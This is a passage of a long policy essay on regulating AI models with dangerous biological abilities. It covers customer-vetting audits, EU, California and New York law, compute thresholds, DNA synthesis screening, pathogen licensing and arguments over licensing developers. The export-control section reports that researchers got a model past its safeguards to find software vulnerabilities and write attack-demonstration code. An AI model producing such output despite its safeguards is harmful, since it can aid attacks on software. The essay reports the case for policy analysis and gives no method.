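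OpenAI's files show only how it treated the applicants it happened to get, so the auditor should also submit test applications. One might come from a registered company with a convincing website but no laboratory. Another might come from a real laboratory, cooperating with the auditor, that describes its research well but has nobody responsible for biosafety. The auditor could also send two nearly identical applications from vaccine companies like Larkfield, one in Boston and one in Nairobi, to test whether location alone changes the decision. A few senior managers and lawyers at OpenAI would need to know about the tests, but the reviewers should not. If OpenAI approved a fake company, the auditor would record the result and close the account without using the model.

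The auditor would then trace a random sample of alarms, perhaps 100, through the monitoring system, recording when the classifier raised each one, when a person first read it, what that person decided and when any restriction took effect. It would also work backwards from closed accounts to see whether earlier alarms had gone unread. A random sample of conversations that set off no alarm would give some idea of what the classifier misses, but because misuse is so rare, the auditor should also add planted examples.

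Finally, the auditor would visit some customers. At Larkfield, it might find that an employee who left in March could still use the model in June. OpenAI's files might not show this, because Larkfield would have filled in every form correctly.

The published report could give the number of approvals, refusals, removals and fake applicants who got in, the share of decisions the virologists disagreed with, and the typical delay before someone read an alarm. None of these figures would help anyone build a weapon. The auditor could give OpenAI the details privately, set a date for each correction, and submit a new batch of fake applications six months later without announcing the date.

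## Laws that already bind developers

No American law requires OpenAI to accept an audit like that one. A European Union regulator has been able to demand some of the same evidence since August 2026. California has required large developers to publish safety plans since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Coverage under all three laws depends partly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

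| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Enforced since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the strictest duties | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies as in California |
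| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The European AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

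A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, but only up to $1 million for a single violation in California.

### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological incidents among the dangers that providers of these models have to address. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk, based on its test results, its number of users or the tools it can operate.

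Article 55 requires providers to evaluate such models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Providers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, describes in more detail how to comply. Signatories send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release it. If someone steals a model's weights, signatories must send an initial report within five days. The public may see only a summary of these documents, or nothing. A company that has not signed the Code must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

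The AI Office can check the information it receives. Under *Article 92*, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can also request documents and order a company to reduce a risk. Because it has these powers and can impose fines, the office comes close to Bovens's idea of a forum. It could presumably request documents showing how OpenAI vets customers for GPT-Rosalind.

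A model can fall under the Act even if only selected customers can use it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as on the EU market once it is available there by any route, including a programming interface. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk uses GPT-Rosalind, so the Act should cover that model. It should also cover Mythos 5, because its underlying model was on sale worldwide as Fable 5.

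The AI Office has new powers but a small staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The EU had given businesses more time to comply with the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), but enforcement against general-purpose models started on schedule. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

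In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report, such as evaluation results.

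SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the AI Office had chosen it, as part of a consortium, to develop evaluations of biological threats. SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models and is one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, so the regulator will depend on some of the same specialists as the companies it regulates. The advantage is that a public body now pays for part of the specialists' work.

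### Reports that nobody can compare

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, concludes that it is difficult for a regulator to tell which company is taking the greatest risk, because the rules let each provider decide how to evaluate biological risks and present the results. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats. OpenAI, for instance, publishes scores alongside its thresholds, while Anthropic's August announcement about Fable 5 gave none.

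GovAI also found that evaluations focus on the public version of a model and cover trusted access less consistently, though trusted access can change the risk a great deal. The AI Office has little information about what happens after release, such as who in the company hears about a worrying discovery and how quickly they must act. A problem like Anthropic's failure to filter its contractors' chats could therefore stay hidden.

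The study makes nine recommendations and puts five areas first:

1. Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access.
2. Set up procedures for monitoring models after release, escalating concerns and reporting biological incidents.
3. Report how well safeguards prevent biological misuse and withstand attack.
4. Tie each capability threshold to a named response.
5. Report uplift in a standard format.

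The first would matter most for GPT-Rosalind and Mythos. The fourth would make a company decide what a threshold requires before a model reaches it. A standard format for uplift would be harder to fill with good evidence, because a company that releases several models a year cannot repeat the eight-week laboratory trial with novices for each one. It would probably report benchmark scores as uplift instead.

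GovAI belongs to the consortium that is developing evaluations for the AI Office, so it may benefit from greater demand for them. But readers can easily confirm its description of the problem by trying to compare two companies' system cards. Some of its recommendations require the AI Office to issue new guidance or revise the Code.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mainly about disclosure. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon is one way this could happen. The definition excludes information already available in much the same form from sources other than AI models, which resembles the idea of uplift.

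A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses these risks, what it does when a model reaches a threshold, and how it protects the weights. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. A good system card could contain all of this. The company must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. This summary should cover a project in which the company's own scientists use an unrestricted model for virology work, if the company considers the risk catastrophic.

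SB 53 makes false claims riskier, but it gives no inspector the right to test a model or read a customer's file. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A company that claimed to vet every customer and secretly vetted none would risk a penalty, but a claim as vague as Anthropic's "generally trigger" would be hard to prove false. Lawyers may also advise companies to promise less in their frameworks, because the frameworks are binding.

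Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The legislature's original version would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version relies on published frameworks and incident reports. New York gives companies less time to report an incident than California usually does, and will have an office dedicated to the subject. Both laws leave the company to judge its own model, so their value depends on whether someone reads these frameworks and reports critically and can discover what they omit.

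### Federal law

Federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or organisation develop one. A company that carelessly sold an attacker access to its model would probably lack the knowledge required for a conviction. Congress has not passed a general law requiring AI developers to test for biological dangers, and the federal testing framework remains voluntary.

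Some politicians and companies want a single national rule that would override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's developers still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. This probably makes the next Congress less likely to override the state laws without replacing them.

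### Small models with dangerous abilities

Legislators used training compute because companies can calculate it before a model is finished and because larger language models tend to be more capable. It works poorly for biological design tools, which can be small yet very good at one dangerous task.

Biohub's *ESM3* reports that the largest version of that protein model, which has 98 billion weights, took more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Evo 2 took an estimated 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, based on a common rule of thumb that multiplies the number of weights (40 billion) by the amount of training data (9.3 trillion letters of DNA) and then by six.

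| Rule | Threshold | Largest ESM3 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | 11 times the threshold | 22 times the threshold |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 11% of the threshold | 22% of the threshold |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | 1% of the threshold | 2% of the threshold |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about the training, security and test results of models above its computing thresholds. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations for general models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one protein model at about six times the lower threshold and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of it. President Trump revoked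 the order on 20 January 2025, and no later American rule has replaced the biological threshold.

Under the EU AI Act, only a general-purpose model can be classed as having systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines generally expect a general-purpose model to have been trained with more than 10²³ operations and to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude that ESM3 escapes meaningful regulation because it produces proteins rather than language. They find this odd because the Act mentions lower barriers to weapons development, and its criteria for designating risky models include biological sequences as a type of input and output.

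They argue that ESM3 is general within biology, since it can predict a protein's structure, suggest its function and design new proteins. They also judge that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, though they acknowledge that these ratings are subjective. They examine ESM3-open but credit it with the training compute of the largest version. ESM3-open has only 1.4 billion weights, so one pass through the 771 billion pieces of training data would have taken about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, well below even the 10²³ threshold. Their legal argument is therefore stronger for the largest version, which people can use only through the company's own service.

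The Commission could treat ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it as having systemic risk, which Qureshi and colleagues consider the easiest short-term remedy. It could also revise its non-binding guidelines. Amending the Act to drop the general-purpose requirement for dangerous models would be more robust but take much longer.

Lowering the compute threshold would cover more tools but still miss small ones, and a developer can make a model more dangerous with little extra computing. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers further trained Evo 2 on data from 110 harmful viruses that infect people, although the original developers had excluded such data. The retrained model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Under the EU guidelines, a start-up that adapts someone else's language model for virology normally becomes the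 provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A rule based on what a tool can do, like RAND's index, would fit the danger better, but it would need regulators who could test hundreds of tools, many of them from university laboratories with no money for compliance.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without an export licence. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models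 for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the Commerce Department's order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it inform a company by private letter that a particular export needs a licence because the item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials often use these letters to stop computer chip sales to particular customers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

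The legal basis was also uncertain because Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive a copy. The department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

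The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers no added capability. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and the government kept its evidence secret.

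On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. 9to5Mac reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic also promised government testers staff, computing power and earlier access to its models and safeguards.

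In less than three weeks, the government obtained commitments that no statute requires. Speed is an advantage if officials discover that a model on public sale could help someone start an epidemic, and they may have intelligence they cannot publish. This case did not concern biology, but Just Security notes that the department can also send these letters about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. A similar order about a biology model might therefore have a firmer legal basis.

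Without a standing procedure, however, outsiders could not tell how serious a bypass had to be to justify the order or what a company had to do to end it, so other developers could not learn from the case how to avoid a similar order. According to Anthropic, the government's testers considered both the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it hard to see what danger the suspension removed. The secrecy also led people to suspect the government's motives. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. OpenAI, meanwhile, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners after what Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes as a request.

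The order also fit the risk poorly because it depended on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American planning an attack could have kept using Fable 5, while a Canadian vaccine researcher would have lost access. Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. That process could still allow an emergency suspension, as long as officials had to justify it to a judge within a few days.

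### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to make it, which usually means buying synthetic DNA. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If Larkfield ordered part of its respiratory virus, the supplier might ask for the biosafety committee's approval before shipping. This check works whether the customer used GPT-Rosalind, a stolen copy of Mythos or no AI at all, so it does not depend on any AI company's honesty or competence.

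Screening depends on the supplier and has technical limits. Chan and colleagues warn that screening software has often relied on similarity to known threats, while AI tools can design sequences that look very different but do the same thing. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA in-house. Screening also wouldn't stop an insider who already has a pathogen, as in the anthrax case.

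Screening of synthetic DNA orders remains largely voluntary. In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not bind companies that spend their own money. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would make screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed a similar duty in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, and Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024.

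Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but an attacker needs only one that does not. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that RAND recommended nine measures in August, including disrupting access to materials. A legal duty to screen would also be fairly easy to enforce. Inspectors could place disguised orders for harmless sequences that screening should flag, and see which suppliers shipped them.

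## Licensing developers of dangerous models

California and New York let a company release a dangerous AI model as long as it publishes the required documents, just as a law that made DNA suppliers screen their orders would still let anyone start selling DNA. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign AI rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that the same few measures recur in them, such as published safety frameworks and risk assessments.

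Under a licensing law, an activity is illegal until an authority is satisfied that it is safe enough, and the authority can later withdraw its permission. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is in biology. Suppose OpenAI's tests could not show whether a new model was Critical. Under a disclosure law, OpenAI could publish that uncertainty and release the model anyway, whereas a licensing regulator could refuse permission because the applicant has to show that the model is safe enough.

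### Company, model, facility and user

A government could license the company that develops a model, the model itself, the facilities where it runs, or the people who use it.

| Licence for | What the authority would examine | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its security, staff and past conduct | A new model more dangerous than any the company has handled before |
| The model | Its abilities and safeguards, separately for each way of offering it | Careless vetting of customers after launch |
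| The facility | The security of data centres that hold the weights, or of automated laboratories that a model can operate | Misuse through the company's ordinary service |
| The user | Identity, purpose, biosafety and supervision of staff | Theft of the weights, and misuse by the developer's own staff |

Aviation combines several of these, with separate approvals for an aircraft's design, the airline and the pilot. For AI, a company licence would be the cheapest to run, but it would leave the company to decide whether each new model was safe. Requiring approval for every model would give that decision to the regulator, though it might have to make a difficult judgement several times a year. A user licence would take vetting away from companies that want to make the sale, and Larkfield could prove its suitability once instead of separately to OpenAI and Anthropic.

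### The Federal Select Agent Program

The United States already licenses physical access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, covers laboratories that possess, use or transfer listed agents, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. At the end of 2024, it had 230 registered organisations, 17% of them commercial, and 8,902 people with approved access.

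If Larkfield's virus were on the list, the company would have to tell officials which agents it wanted, who would handle them, what work they would do and where. Officials would inspect the site before issuing a certificate, which would allow only the work described in it. Larkfield would need further approval to add a laboratory room or start a new line of research. Officials approved 960 such changes in 2024, including 126 new research objectives. Organisations normally have to renew their registration at least every three years. OpenAI's published rules for GPT-Rosalind don't include a renewal requirement like this.

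Everyone with access also needs a security risk assessment from the FBI, an electronic records check for legal bars to access that is valid for three years. In 2024, the programme granted 4,210 approvals and the FBI identified 18 people as barred, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. A records check reveals little about someone's intentions, and the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would probably have passed it. For the most dangerous agents, the regulations therefore also require employers to assess whether staff are suitable, before and after they get access.

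Each organisation must name a responsible official who has the authority to act for it and answers to the government for its compliance. The government approves any replacement, as it did 46 times in 2024. Inspectors therefore always have one person to question, who cannot claim that safety was another department's job.

The programme carried out 196 inspections that year. Laboratories must also report any theft, loss or release immediately, and a release includes exposing a worker inside the building. In 2024 they reported 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts, and nobody fell ill. In 2023, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories reported 215 releases and one worker became ill. The increase may mean only that laboratories are reporting more of their small accidents. AI companies publish no comparable count of near misses in biology.

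Someone who possesses a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. The statute also allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation. Officials seldom use their strongest powers. In 2024, they suspended or revoked no registrations, put one organisation on a corrective plan, referred one for possible fines and reported 14 matters to the FBI.

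The small number of violations could mean that most laboratories comply, as the programme believes, or that inspectors are lenient. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the programme was not fully independent, because some of the laboratories it oversees belong to the departments that run it. The programme's safety record is better evidence. Since 2003, it has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness among the public from work in regulated laboratories. This shows that a licensing scheme can operate for two decades while research on dangerous pathogens continues, though it doesn't prove that the rules prevented a disaster.

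### Applying the rules to a biology model

| Rule for a laboratory | Equivalent for a developer |
|---|---|
| Register the agents, rooms and work | Register each dangerous model, every place that holds its weights, and each way of offering it |
| Clear everyone who can reach the agents | Clear everyone who can copy the weights or use an unrestricted version |
| Name a responsible official | Name an executive with the authority to take the model offline |
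| Get approval before transferring an agent | Get approval before sending the weights to another company, which also needs a licence |
| Accept inspections | Let inspectors test the safeguards and read vetting files and alarm logs |
| Report thefts, losses and releases | Report stolen weights, disabled filters and dangerous answers that got through |
| Face suspension, fines or prosecution | Face the same penalties |

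Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to tell the regulator that its filters for contractors were missing as soon as it found out. It would also have had to register its own scientists' research using Mythos 5.

The analogy fails partly because software is easy to copy. Pathogens can multiply too, but growing them takes equipment, skill and time. A laboratory that gives up its registration must document that it has destroyed its stock or transferred it to another registered laboratory. A developer could delete a model in front of an inspector and still have another copy. Withdrawing a licence would therefore stop the company's lawful sales but not guarantee that the model was gone.

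The Select Agent Program also depends on a list. A laboratory can check whether it has Ebola virus in its freezer, but a model's abilities have no such clear boundary. Chan and colleagues point out that developers and policymakers have not agreed on which capabilities create the greatest risk. Even for pathogens, the law requires a review of the list every two years, according to Justia's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024), and an AI company may release many models in that time.

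A regulator could use test scores instead of a list. LawAI, a research institute, argues that thresholds are useful even though they are somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit of 65 miles per hour that could as well be 66. But methods for measuring biological capabilities are less settled than those for measuring speed, and OpenAI had to retire two of its biology tests within months. It would be safer to require a licence if a model showed any of several warning signs, such as a high score on a current test, training on the most dangerous pathogen data, or a High rating from its own developer. Relying on the developer's rating alone would give companies a reason to rate their models lower.

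Slow licensing is another difficulty. Laboratories sent the Select Agent Program three new applications in 2024, and it approved one that year. Another 12 applications from earlier years were still pending, including two from 2019. A laboratory that plans to study a pathogen for a decade can tolerate some delay, but an AI model could be obsolete before it got its licence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

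Amodei has compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. But certification does not always work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, but two almost new aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

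The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this, and only a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. In October 2019, a panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's planned checks were adequate. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the US transportation department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change.

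The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described commercial pressure and conflicts of interest. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure.

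The FAA was also slow to use its power to withdraw permission. After the first crash, it estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, because most of the people who understand the models work for the companies that make them. Delegation can be justified. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the FAA's use of it in January 2020, and Congress kept it in that year's reforms but required the FAA to approve the individual representatives. A company's staff could reasonably run routine tests of a biology model, but the regulator should use its own people to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards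 work. The regulator should also test the final version, since a late change to a classifier could matter as much as the late change to MCAS.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

In June 2026, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay about how slowly politics moves compared with AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for several dangers, including biological weapons. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. It would cover neither Evo 2 nor the largest ESM3, which were trained with less computation.

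Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill, which leaked in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Gujarat's old system of pollution audits suggests that this condition is not enough, because developers would still choose which evaluator to hire next time.

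Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might have made a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. The word "imminent" would have been a problem especially in biology, since an attacker might need months in a laboratory after getting a model's help. The draft also put the burden of proof on the government, so it was not a licensing scheme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law, partly because some of Amodei's ideas were so new. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*,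 reports that Anthropic later said it would revise the bill.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a stronger law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) explains that companies would have to assess a model when they started training it or using it internally, even if they never sold it. Government agencies, or private testers they licensed, would check for biological and other dangers. The government could block a training run as well as a release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

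Amodei also wants a qualified agency to stop models that reach a capability threshold without safeguards to match. Parekh thinks this comes close to a "license to train", because the agency could act even when no disaster was imminent. For biology, that would be a large improvement on the October draft. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on the most capable AI but, as Parekh notes, gave the government no role in enforcing them.

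Any such law would have to specify what happens if the testers run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised another proposed framework that required a government test before release but did not let the testers block the model. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release it anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through before it had finished testing them. Under a true licence, the developer would have to wait, which protects the public but gives the company a strong reason to complain about delays.

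### Private certifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed instead in their 2023 paper *Regulatory Markets* that the government license private regulators to achieve outcomes it chooses. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to develop better and cheaper methods. The government would check the results and could withdraw a regulator's licence. This could help with the shortage of state expertise, since a private body can offer virologists and AI specialists higher salaries than a government usually pays.

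California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, was a weaker version of the idea. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and uncertified models would remain legal, but developers that sought certification would get some legal protection if sued over harm. In his November plan, by contrast, Amodei says that following the rules should not shield a company from liability.

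Competition among private certifiers might improve their methods, but it might also reward the most lenient certifiers. The government would have to repeat some of their tests to find out whether this was happening. The Institute for Security and Technology also doubts that a new private industry is worth creating for about five frontier laboratories, and thinks the government could do the assessments faster and more independently. Private certifiers make more sense for biological design tools, because there are so many of these tools.

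### Certifying laboratories that use AI

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Sudarshan and Hersman, proposes a requirement for users instead of developers. A laboratory would need a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before using a model with sufficiently dangerous biological abilities. Sudarshan and Hersman are concerned about accidents as well as attacks, because AI may encourage inexperienced laboratories to attempt work they cannot do safely. They also want a central register of incidents and near misses that builds on the Select Agent Program's reports, and rules for when automated laboratories must stop an experiment.

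A certificate would give OpenAI better evidence about Larkfield than a well-written application, because someone would have inspected the laboratory. It could also help an unknown laboratory in Nairobi if American companies accepted certificates from Kenyan inspectors. But it would not reveal a competent scientist's bad intentions, so developers would still need to monitor certified users.

### Panjabi's triggers

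In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Raj Panjabi, then a senior biosecurity official at the White House, had to advise whether to brief the president at once. His team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting.

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that AI needs the same discipline and proposes three triggers, each paired with an action.

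| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve an experimental problem that used to require expert judgement | Independent evaluators attack models before release to find their weaknesses |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and ways to trace what the tools produce |
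| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA machines screen more widely |

These triggers are better than a benchmark score because they concern what people can do in a laboratory. But some of the actions have to come before the trigger. For example, a DNA supplier may not be able to tell that an order came from an AI tool unless the tool already adds a watermark.

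A licensing law could also require the developer to suspend the relevant abilities for most customers within two days of a report of one of these events, until the regulator had reviewed the evidence. The law would need to define "substantially", for instance by setting the trigger at 20% of novices completing the central tasks of the 2025 laboratory trial with a model's help, compared with about 5% in that trial. A rule like this would make it harder for a regulator to do what the FAA did after the first crash, when it estimated the danger and let the aircraft keep flying.

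### Arguments for licensing

Most companies can sell a product without permission because courts can make them pay if it injures someone. This works poorly for a catastrophe, because no AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic that killed millions. The threat of a lawsuit or fine also does little to deter a company from taking risks so large that they would bankrupt it anyway. A licence requires a check before the harm occurs, while it can still be prevented.

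Licensing also gives outsiders access to evidence that companies could otherwise withhold. A company that needs permission to operate cannot easily refuse to show an inspector its vetting files. If it lied in its application, it would risk losing the right to sell the model, a much larger penalty than a fine under California's law.

A company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive. The White House accord that AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 calls for stronger internal controls on biological and other risks, but Panjabi points out that it mostly lets the companies decide what those controls are and when a risk is serious. Amodei also thinks voluntary measures are insufficient, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

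David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has replied that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). That is true, and a company that thinks its model is too dangerous should not release it, whatever the law allows. But a company that waits alone loses customers, and the public may face much the same danger from a competitor's model. A company loses fewer customers by waiting when a rule binds every developer.

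### Arguments against licensing

Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to write rules that serve its own interest. He argues that testing and auditing are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can afford, but that they would be unworkable for the many small custom models businesses use. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but notes that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow down. A licence that froze the market would benefit whichever company was ahead.

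Anthropic's June framework would exempt small firms, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. A better design would license only models with specific biological abilities, whatever the developer's size. RAND's index rated fewer than a quarter of the leading biological tools Red, so most developers would never need a licence. The government could charge fees in proportion to revenue and pay for university laboratories' tests. This would answer much of Sacks's objection about cost, though large companies would still find it easier to hire lawyers and former regulators.

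Slower medical progress is a more serious drawback, because patients may die while a useful model waits for approval. Suppose delaying a new model by three months held up treatments and caused 3,000 deaths. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of a pandemic killing three million people by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody knows the deaths from delay or the reduction in pandemic risk well enough to do this calculation for a real model.

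The Select Agent Program's record is only weak evidence of how much licensing slows research. The number of registered organisations has generally fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew over the ten years to 2024. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but the paperwork may have led others to leave. A regulator could limit delays to research by requiring a licence only for a model's dangerous functions, so that doctors and most biologists could use the rest immediately. It could also promise a decision within a fixed time and give certified laboratories early access during an outbreak.

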